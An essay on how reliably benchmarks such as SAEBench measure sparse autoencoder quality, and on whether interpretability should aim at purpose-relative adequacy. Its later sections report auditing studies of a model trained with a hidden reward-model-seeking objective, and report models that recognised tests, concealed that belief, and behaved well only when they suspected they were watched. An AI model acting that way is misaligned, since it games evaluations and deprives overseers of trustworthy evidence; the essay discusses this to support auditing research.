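Most comparisons between SAEs rest on benchmark scores, so it matters how reliable those scores are. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited it in May 2026. The audit covers sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability, and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. It leaves out unlearning and absorption. Chanin ran the tests repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and checked some of the scores against known features in synthetic data.

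### Rerunning one SAE

SAEBench samples data at random and trains small classifiers for several of its tests, so the same SAE can get a different score each time. Chanin ran every test five times on a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. In the table, "variation" is the standard deviation of the five scores as a percentage of their mean. The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score for the difference to be statistically reliable if a researcher tests each one once. This gap is about 3.93 standard deviations, because both scores are noisy and five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

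| Test | Mean score | Variation (%) | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 2.8 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4 | 0.031 |
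| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 2.8 | 0.039 |

On TPP with 50 latents, one SAE would have to beat another by 0.083, nearly as much as the score itself. Averaging five runs of each SAE would reduce the required gap to about 0.03. The noise also depends on the SAE. With 20 latents, TPP varied by 36 percent on this SAE but by only 3.5 percent on an SAE for GPT-2 small.

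RAVEL's disentanglement score is much more stable between runs than the two scores it averages, cause and isolation. Those two each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02. If they had varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would have been about 0.013, but it was only 0.001. So when cause went up between runs, isolation must have gone down by almost the same amount. A researcher can rely on the disentanglement score from a single run, but not on the cause score, which measures how often the edits changed the fact they were meant to change.

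### Following SAEs through training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at regular intervals during training. Most scores rose, but with 500 latents ablated, both SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs. With 10 latents ablated, TPP rose in all four, but SCR still fell in both BatchTopK SAEs.

Chanin concludes that the falling scores would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. This overstates the result, because the measured decline starts only after the first 100 million tokens, when the SAEs had already learned a good deal. In a separate check with 10 latents, an SAE with random weights scored close to zero on both tests.

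The SAEs may really have gotten worse at these tasks. Training rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, not removing gender from a profession classifier. For example, if further training splits a gender latent into several narrower ones, ablating a fixed number of latents will remove less of the concept. A falling score is therefore a reason to suspect the test, but it doesn't by itself show that the test is broken.

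The audit also measured how well each test distinguishes SAEs, by dividing the differences between the four SAEs' scores by the variation in scores from one checkpoint to the next. Squared reconstruction error had the highest ratio, 14, but even a lookup table could score perfectly on it. The ratio was 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 1.8 for automated interpretability and about 1 for RAVEL's cause score, where picking the better SAE from a single checkpoint is close to chance.

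To see whether the tests agree, Chanin ranked the four SAEs by each score and calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings. The correlations averaged 0.44. The average was only 0.08 for another four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. The rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4), although with only four SAEs this could easily be chance.

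Noise is the more likely explanation for the disagreement here, though some disagreement would be expected anyway, since different tasks can favour different SAEs. Chanin trained each of the similar SAEs from three random seeds, and only seven of the 34 scores showed a clear difference between the variants. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On nine scores, a different variant came out best for each seed, which is no more than chance would produce.

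This matters most for small improvements, such as a new sparsity penalty that raises a score by 0.01. The large leads of Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench are safer evidence, although SCR and TPP are two of the five measures they led.

### An answer key made of synthetic data

A test can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, which generates artificial activation vectors from 16,384 features with known directions. Each vector has 768 entries, and the generator builds it in four steps:

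1. It decides at random which features are present. The most common ones have a probability of 40 percent and the rarest 0.05 percent, and some tend to occur together.
2. It applies a hierarchy. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only if its parent, "dog", does, and only one child of the same parent can occur at a time.
3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, which for a child depends partly on the strength of its parent.
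4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant.

On average, 34 features are present at once. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because researchers assume the same is true of SAEs for real language models.

Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the true features. One matches latents with true features and averages the similarity of their directions, much as Song and colleagues did to compare two dictionaries. The other is an F1 score for whether each latent fires when its feature is present. The two scores can disagree, so "quality" has more than one meaning even when the true features are known. As L0 rises, the directions usually stay about as accurate or improve slightly, but in most designs the F1 score falls because latents fire when their features are absent.

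On this data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although they reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features badly. When the vectors had fewer entries, so that features overlapped more, the matching pursuit SAEs' reconstruction improved and their recovery got worse, apparently because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features. Replacing the SAE's simple encoder with a more powerful search may therefore make recovery worse, although Choi and colleagues recovered the true dictionary with such a method on simpler synthetic data.

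Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the synthetic vectors and wrote artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text or a real model, so Chanin could not include them. The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the SAEs matched their ranking by the accuracy of their directions.

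| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores correlated reasonably well with the ground truth, but with 16 latents almost every SAE scored above 0.99, so the scores barely separated good SAEs from mediocre ones. SCR correlated positively with the ground truth when it used 10 latents and negatively when it used 500. TPP with 500 latents is harder to judge. It fell during training on the real model, but here it correlated positively with the accuracy of the directions (0.60) and negatively with the F1 score (−0.49).

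Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, made of the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right activation values. On SCR with 10 latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because the test always ablates ten latents. The perfect dictionary may need only one or two for the unwanted concept, so the others may carry information that the classifier should keep.

Because of these results and the noise, Chanin advises researchers not to use SCR or TPP at all. The case against them is good but not conclusive. The settings of the synthetic data are guesses, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how they are related. The data is also built on the assumption that every feature is a direction. When Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strengths vary, the correlation between SCR with 10 latents and the accuracy of the directions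 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each correlation comes from only five SAEs.

The audit's argument against SCR and TPP is also partly circular, because it relies on the synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* cites its agreement with SAEBench, including the good results of Matryoshka SAEs there, as evidence that this data is realistic, and those results came partly from SCR and TPP. The argument still has other support, because Matryoshka SAEs also did well on other SAEBench tests and the synthetic data reproduces other findings, such as the advantage of ordinary probes over SAE probes.

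Even when the true features are known, it is unclear which SAE design is best. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same synthetic data, but used their own settings and a somewhat different recovery score. TopK scored highest and Matryoshka lowest.

### Chess and Othello

Board games fall between synthetic data and ordinary text, because the network is real but researchers can list facts that it should represent. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models, one trained on chess games and one on Othello games, with each game given only as a list of moves. The chess model still makes a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, and a linear probe can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

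For chess, the list has one property for each kind of piece on each square, such as "there is a white knight on f3", which makes 768 in all. The coverage score finds the best single latent for each property and averages their F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{i,\,t}\,F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

Here $G$ is the list of properties, $i$ is a latent, and $t$ is the threshold above which the latent counts as active. The other score is board reconstruction. For each property, it selects every latent for which the property holds at least 95 percent of the time when the latent is active. It predicts that the property holds whenever any of those latents is active, then compares the predicted board with the real one.

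| Score | Linear probe | SAE on the trained network | SAE on a network with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The SAEs could rebuild most of the board although few properties had a single good latent. This can happen if each latent covers only some of a property's cases. For example, a latent that fires on a white knight on f3 only in one common opening will rarely be wrong, but it will miss a white knight on f3 in other board positions. Several such latents together can recover the property.

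SAEs with 8,192 latents also scored better on these tests than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures, L0 and loss recovered.

People still choose the list of properties. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually track "my king" and "the opponent's king", depending on whose turn it is, rather than the white king and the black king. They therefore used only positions in which White was about to move. If they had included Black's turns too, a latent that tracked "my king" perfectly would have looked like a poor detector of the white king. So researchers can know the rules of a game without knowing which features a network has. A low coverage score could mean that the SAE missed a feature, or that the network never had a separate feature for that property.

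### SAEs on untrained networks

In the board games, the SAE's scores nearly vanished when the network had random weights. With ordinary text they may not. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. (A transformer is the type of network that most language models use.)

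In this version of automated interpretability, a language model judged whether the words marked in a text fit a latent's description. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Their reconstruction scores were often similar too. In a control that gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, the interpretability scores dropped almost to chance.

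The control's high scores may be possible because, even in a network with random weights, the word "dog" produces the same input vector every time it appears, and later layers partly preserve that vector. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "dog", and the description "fires on the word dog" is accurate and deserves its high score. But the latent reflects the input text, since the network has learned nothing about dogs.

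Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would reveal the difference and tried the entropy of each latent's activity over words:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

In this formula, $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over the texts that activate it most. A latent that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models.

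High entropy does not prove that a feature is meaningful, since the control had the highest entropy. But the comparison shows that the interpretability score failed to reflect a real difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, and in the smallest models the interpretability scores were higher for the trained version.

They also suggest why board games gave a clearer result. In language, a concept often matches a word that appears rarely, so even the raw input has a sparse structure that people find meaningful. A fork in chess, where one piece attacks two others at once, does not correspond to any single move in the text, so a network has to compute it.

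### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and put the randomness into the SAE. If training gives an SAE meaningful features, they reasoned, it should clearly beat an SAE that cannot learn some of its parts. They tried three restrictions:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions stay at their random starting values.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each latent are random, and only the thresholds and the dictionary's directions can learn.
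- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.

In their headline result, such SAEs score 0.87 on interpretability (compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs), 0.69 on sparse probing (compared with 0.72), and 0.73 on RAVEL (compared with 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The next table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

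| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the one with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL. The encoder could learn freely in both, which matters because some tests never use the decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling a trained SAE's dictionary so that each latent had another latent's direction. Probing and interpretability scores stayed the same, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero.

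A frozen decoder is therefore a weak check on probing, because the encoder, which probing measures, is still trained. A frozen encoder is a better check. It scored 0.638, about the same as the 65 percent that single neurons reached in SAEBench. Its latents were also much less interpretable, with only about 30 percent scoring above 0.7. The frozen decoder is the informative baseline for RAVEL, which uses the dictionary's directions. It scored between 0.57 and 0.62 in single runs at an L0 of 160 or more, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. Scores on both tests therefore drop when the part they depend on is random.

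The soft-frozen SAE did match the trained one on RAVEL, but its directions are far from random. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it. The latent may move to

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The limit therefore allows a latent to become about 30 times more aligned with a feature than chance would make it. Combining latents helps further, because their random parts point in different directions and partly cancel. Four such latents, added together, have a similarity of about 0.83 to the feature, and 16 have about 0.95. RAVEL lets a trained mask choose as many latents as it needs.

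Korznikov and colleagues argue that the limit leaves almost no room for learning. They calculate that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10^315 chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions. This is a good argument that no single latent can point exactly along the feature, but it doesn't rule out partial alignment, which may be enough for an edit to work.

Their follow-up experiment suggests that the RAVEL score depends on how far the directions can move. As they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. When the directions were fixed, it was about 0.56. They describe the scores as largely stable, and the drop is small over the range they tested, but even at 0.95 a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.31 to a feature.

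They also found that the directions in ordinary SAEs change very little early in training. After 5 percent of training, one SAE explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, though most of its directions were still close to where they had started. They take this as a sign that SAEs succeed by making small adjustments to a random dictionary. If so, the soft-frozen SAE is not very different from an ordinary one, and their similar scores are unsurprising.

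The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs also looks weaker over the full set of experiments, which covers two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are not good evidence that the methods perform equally well. In the second Gemma layer and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, and all the baselines scored close to them mainly because none of the SAEs could do the task.

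Random baselines are still useful for interpreting scores. Random detectors reach a probing accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for learned detectors and 0.5 for guessing, so most of the improvement over guessing doesn't require learned detectors. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

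### Which faults count

Chanin defines SAE quality as "the degree to which the trained latent directions align with semantically meaningful features". On synthetic data, this means how well the directions match the features that generated the vectors. By that standard, a test that ranks the perfect dictionary below 11 trained SAEs is faulty.

Someone who only wants to remove gender bias from a classifier need not accept the standard that the perfect dictionary should score highest. If an imperfect SAE removes more of the bias with the same number of ablated latents, it is the better tool for that job. For this person, its higher score is correct and shows that the true features are not always the best ones to use under a given procedure.

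This defence works for people with a classifier to repair, but they would measure the repaired classifier directly and have little use for SCR. It works less well for researchers who use SCR as a diagnostic test to compare SAEs in general. For them, the score's main value is as evidence about the dictionary, which it provides only if it tracks something about the dictionary that they care about.

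The same goes for scores that fall during training. Someone with a practical task can keep an earlier checkpoint. The fall is a problem only for those who assume that more training brings an SAE closer to the network's own features, and there is reason to doubt this because the training objective encourages splitting and absorption.

Noisy scores are a problem on either view. A dictionary is adequate for a task only if it meets the standard in nearly all uses, and one run of a noisy test is not enough to show that. Suppose the standard for TPP with 50 latents were 0.08. The SAE that Chanin tested averages 0.094, but if its scores follow a normal distribution, it would score below 0.08 in about one run in four. A noisy score is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found true features.

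Sensitivity to arbitrary settings is also a fault for both, though this depends on what a researcher concludes. Ablating 10 latents and ablating 500 are different procedures, and someone with a task may reasonably prefer a different SAE for each. The mistake is to report the result of one procedure as showing which SAE is better at removing concepts. Users have no reason to care about some other settings, such as how many examples SCR's internal classifier processes at a time. When Chanin changed only that number, from 16 to 64, the correlation with the true directions fell from 0.79 to 0.54.

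A test may fail to distinguish two similar SAEs because they are equally good at the task. Whatever the reason, the result doesn't support a claim that one improves on the other.

If a random baseline (an SAE with random parts) does a downstream task as well as a trained SAE, someone who only needs the task done can use a dictionary that takes less training. For someone who wants to know what the network represents, the same result means that the score is not evidence of learned features.

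Chanin's suggested repairs include more datasets for each test and more reliable internal classifiers, which should help everyone. But choosing the number of ablated latents so that SCR best tracks true features on synthetic data would make it a better guide to a dictionary's accuracy and possibly a worse guide to how well the dictionary removes a concept the way a particular user intends.

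## Whether adequacy for a purpose is a coherent aim

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both stopped treating a complete account of a network as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks, which meant splitting them into parts that people can interpret and working out how those parts produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to research that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

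In the pragmatic programme, researchers first name a "North Star", Nanda and colleagues' term for the real goal, such as catching a model that is secretly scheming. They then choose a proxy task, a downstream task on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by reconstruction error at a given L0. The team now thinks this slowed it down, because nobody could tell how much a somewhat lower error mattered. Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss real deception.

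Critics can object that adequacy for a purpose does not identify a single best dictionary, makes dictionaries redundant, or neglects the purposes that matter most. Someone who believes there is a correct decomposition can also argue that success at enough tasks would be evidence that a dictionary is correct.

### Weighing one task against another

The objection from relativity starts from the definition of adequacy:

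1. A dictionary is adequate only for a stated task, under a stated procedure, measure and standard.
2. People have different tasks and different standards.
3. So no dictionary is good without qualification, and anyone who sets out to find a good one has no definite target.

The premises are true, but once someone has specified a use, whether a dictionary is adequate for it is still a matter of fact, and the person who specified the use can be wrong about the answer. Likewise, it can be a fact that a ladder is long enough to reach a shelf and too short to reach the roof. The difficulty arises when someone wants the best dictionary for a set of tasks, because they then have to say how much each task counts.

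Suppose dictionary A scores 0.90 on detecting concepts and 0.60 on removing them, while dictionary B scores 0.80 on both. If detection has weight $w$ and removal has weight $1-w$, the overall scores are

$$S_A = 0.90w + 0.60(1-w) = 0.60 + 0.30w, \qquad S_B = 0.80$$

A is better than B when the weight on detection, $w$, is above 2/3, worse when it is below, and tied with B at 2/3. Further experiments on the dictionaries could not determine the right weight.

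Giving every task the same weight is not neutral, because the result depends on the scale of each score. With equal weights, A averages 0.75 and B averages 0.80. Suppose the detection score is an accuracy for which guessing earns 0.50. If we rescale it so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect detector still earns 1, A's detection score becomes 0.80 and B's becomes 0.60. The dictionaries themselves have not changed, but both now average 0.70.

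People who need a minimum score on each task don't have to weight the tasks. Suppose a third dictionary, C, scores 0.84 on detection and 0.70 on removal. On the original scale, A has a higher weighted average than C whenever $w$ is above 0.625, and B does whenever $w$ is below about 0.71, so C never has the highest. But C is the only one of the three that is adequate for someone who needs at least 0.82 on detection and 0.65 on removal. A benchmark that published only weighted averages would not show that C meets this person's needs.

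Some comparisons need neither weights nor standards. A dictionary that scored 0.92 and 0.85 would beat the other three on both tasks, so anyone who cared only about these tasks should prefer it. Relativity to a purpose rules out only a complete ranking that holds for everybody.

The search for a correct decomposition faces a similar problem when recovery is imperfect. Even on synthetic data with known features, one SAE can have more accurate directions while another has latents that fire at the right times more often. Someone who asks which SAE is closer to the truth has to decide how much each kind of accuracy matters.

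In the pragmatic programme, researchers can use their real goal, the North Star, to decide how much weight to give each task. A task counts to the extent that success on it should make them more confident of progress towards that goal. Two teams may still rank the same dictionaries differently because their goals differ.

### When the concept is already known

The redundancy objection is more damaging in practice. To score a dictionary on a typical task, someone has to name a concept and supply labelled examples of it. Anyone who has those can also train a probe, compute a difference of means or write a prompt, and in most of the large comparisons one of these did at least as well as SAE latents. A good score therefore shows that the dictionary can do a task that other methods can already do, which is no reason to decompose activations.

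Nanda and colleagues accept much of this. When there is a clear thing to study, they would rather build a dataset for it than look through latents. They mention one counterexample, in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers of personal information, but the SAE did worse than the alternative on English-only data.

The objection assumes, however, that the user knows which concept to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) bases its defence of SAEs on cases where the user does not. In detection, steering and unlearning, the user supplies the concept, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs or asking for less sycophantic answers. In discovery, the user asks a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the method returns the concept as an answer. "Unknown" here only means that the researcher cannot say in advance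 which concept answers the question. A researcher who is familiar with surprise, for example, may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Researchers have offered two reasons why SAEs lose on known concepts. First, an SAE's reconstruction can contain no more information about a token than the original activation vector. Second, developers have trained language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting a strong way to steer them. The first reason is incomplete, because a method with less information can still perform better when examples are scarce if it discards mostly noise. Researchers tried SAE probes partly because they hoped for this.

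One of their two main examples of discovery is an experiment by Movva and others on texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their engagement levels. It had three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text.
2. Select the latents whose activations predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe what those latents respond to, and treat each description as a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests get more clicks".

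This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

A latent can also be useful for discovery even if it is too inaccurate to use as a detector. For example, a latent that fires on only half of the headlines about protests may still lead researchers to correctly hypothesize that protests matter. They can then test that hypothesis without the SAE by labeling every headline for protests.

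In the other example, which concerns what happens inside a model, Lindsey and others at Anthropic used methods closely related to SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". As soon as the model finished the first line, latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active, which suggested that it had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line. Intervention experiments confirmed this. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the poem. The latent also had to be precise, since one that fired on all animals could not have shown that the model had planned this particular rhyme.

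These cases answer the redundancy objection, but only for discovery. A benchmark in which the tester supplies the concept doesn't measure what the dictionary contributed in either case. The headline experiment also gives no reason to believe the latents are the network's own features, because it studied headlines rather than the network. An SAE that split the embeddings in a way the network never uses would have been just as good, as long as the hypotheses held up.

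Peng and colleagues also sorted the results into known and unknown concepts after the results were in. The negative results come from large comparisons with several baselines, while some of the positive ones, including the poem, are case studies, which show that a method can find something but not how often it fails. Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may be useful for known concepts as well.

### Hiding an objective and looking for it

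To test discovery fairly, the tester needs to know an answer that the investigator does not. In auditing experiments, the tester creates such an answer by planting something in a model.

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and others. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score its answers during training, even where the graders' preferences are mistaken. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 such preferences, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and then rewarded it for acting on 47 of them. The model also acted on the other five, so it had learned something more general than the 47 behaviours it was rewarded for.

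Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour.

Nanda and colleagues admire the experiment and use it to argue that a proxy task can be about understanding a model. But they note that the training data included a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real hidden goal. Four teams are also too few to isolate the value of SAEs, because the team that failed lacked the weights and the data as well as the SAEs, and the other teams could combine tools.

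Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in the later paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to that model's training data. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods corroborated these findings.

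Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, look for hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model without a dictionary or any training. They use the model's own neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model helped an auditor find what the fine-tuning had planted. On known concepts the familiar pattern held, with neurons detecting harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did, however, steer the model about as well as trained methods.

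So the redundancy objection comes back in a weaker form. Discovery is a good reason to have some tool that works without labels, but SAEs still have to be compared with other tools of that kind. Auditing can settle which tool is better, because it has a definite task, a definite measure (whether and how quickly the auditor finds the planted behaviour) and natural baselines. A fair comparison would give auditors the same model and amount of time and vary only the tool.

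### Purposes nobody has listed

For many people, the point of interpretability is to be ready for problems nobody has thought of yet. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of this hope by Elhage and others, who wrote in 2021 that reverse engineering might even help with "anticipating the safety problems of powerful future models". *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of Nanda and colleagues' programme, describes the search for full understanding as a "slow burn bet" whose benefits nobody can specify in advance.

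One argument for a decomposition that is independent of any purpose is that a safety team will sometimes need a concept that no test covered. A dictionary's test scores don't show whether it will work for such a concept. The correct decomposition would already contain the concept if the network uses it.

A defender of task tests can answer that researchers don't need to know a future task to estimate how a dictionary would do on it. They can draw tasks at random from a large and varied pool, and keep some of them hidden until the dictionary is finished. If a dictionary meets its standard on all $n$ of the hidden tasks, the highest failure rate $p$ in the whole pool that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is given by

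$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets for probing. If the dictionary passed that many hidden tasks without a failure, we could infer that it fails on at most about 2.7 percent of the pool.

But this covers only tasks that resemble those in the pool. If the pool contains languages, professions and news topics, a perfect record is little evidence that the dictionary will work for deception. A stricter test would hold back whole kinds of task, for example by developing the dictionary on languages and professions and testing it on a model's beliefs about its user. There is reason to expect worse results on such a test, because one recent SAE design outperformed other designs on all of SAEBench's probing tasks but gained very little on the broader set of 113. No sampling method can include a concept that appears only in models nobody has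 built.

Researchers can also wait until a new purpose arises and then build what they need. Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. People had speculated for years that models might recognise tests, but this had hardly appeared in practice before 2025. SAEs did no better than the ordinary steering direction, although researchers had hoped SAEs would find clean directions for such concepts.

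In this case a general method for making directions was enough, without a dictionary that already contained the right one. But somebody first had to notice that the model was recognising tests, and that part of the argument still holds. Researchers can often notice such behaviour by reading what a model writes. Lindsey reports that this is getting harder because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's team also investigates incidents in which models behaved badly, and must find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, often without knowing beforehand which concept will matter.

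Even so, the tool may not have to be a correct decomposition. Finding an unexpected concept is itself a purpose, and auditing experiments can test how well a tool serves it. If auditors regularly find planted behaviours of many unrelated kinds, we have some reason to trust their tools to find a kind that nobody planted. That reason is weaker if real problems are harder to detect than planted ones, which seems likely.

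The argument also gives a reason to want the correct decomposition but no way to recognise it. A team that hopes its dictionary contains every concept the model uses can check only for concepts it has thought of. Stitching experiments by Leask and colleagues showed that current dictionaries have gaps, so a concept's absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks it.

The remaining disagreement is about how researchers should spend their time. Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, and agree that some of the field should pursue it. But they think too many researchers are already drawn to it, and recommend setting a time limit in advance (their own team often aims for two weeks), then looking for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. A speculative project that needs ten years to become useful would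 fail that check many times. They reply that the check is meant to make people decide whether to continue, but they also advise against extending a project more than once without finding such a task.

### Success at many tasks as evidence of correctness

The three objections so far treat usefulness and correctness as rivals. They could also be connected:

1. A dictionary succeeds at many unrelated tasks that its designers had not planned for.
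2. If its latents are the features that the network uses, such success is to be expected.
3. If they are not, it is a remarkable coincidence.
4. So the success is evidence that the latents are the network's own features.

Philosophers of science call this form of reasoning the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the success of science would be a miracle unless its theories were at least roughly true. Larry Laudan replied with a list of successful theories that turned out to be false, such as the theory that heat is a fluid.

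For dictionaries, the strength of the argument depends on two probabilities. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the dictionary is correct, and $E$ the evidence that it passed the tests. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction is how much more likely the success is with a correct dictionary than with an incorrect one. Suppose a correct dictionary has a 0.9 probability of passing each task, and an incorrect but usable one has a 0.6 probability. One success multiplies the odds of correctness by 1.5. Ten successes multiply them by about 58, provided the tasks are independent. If all ten depend on the same thing, such as having latents for a few informative words, then a dictionary that passes one will usually pass them all, and the factor stays close to 1.5. Much of the existing evidence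 is of this kind. The gender task, for example, can be largely solved with latents for words such as "she" and "his".

The number of tasks does not matter if the procedure is flexible enough. When a trained mask can select any number of latents, or a program can combine a hundred of them, an incorrect dictionary may pass as often as a correct one. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the dictionary is correct by a factor of 1. On some tests the factor could even be below 1. Chanin's perfect dictionary scored below some trained SAEs on SCR with ten latents, so a high score there may count slightly against correctness.

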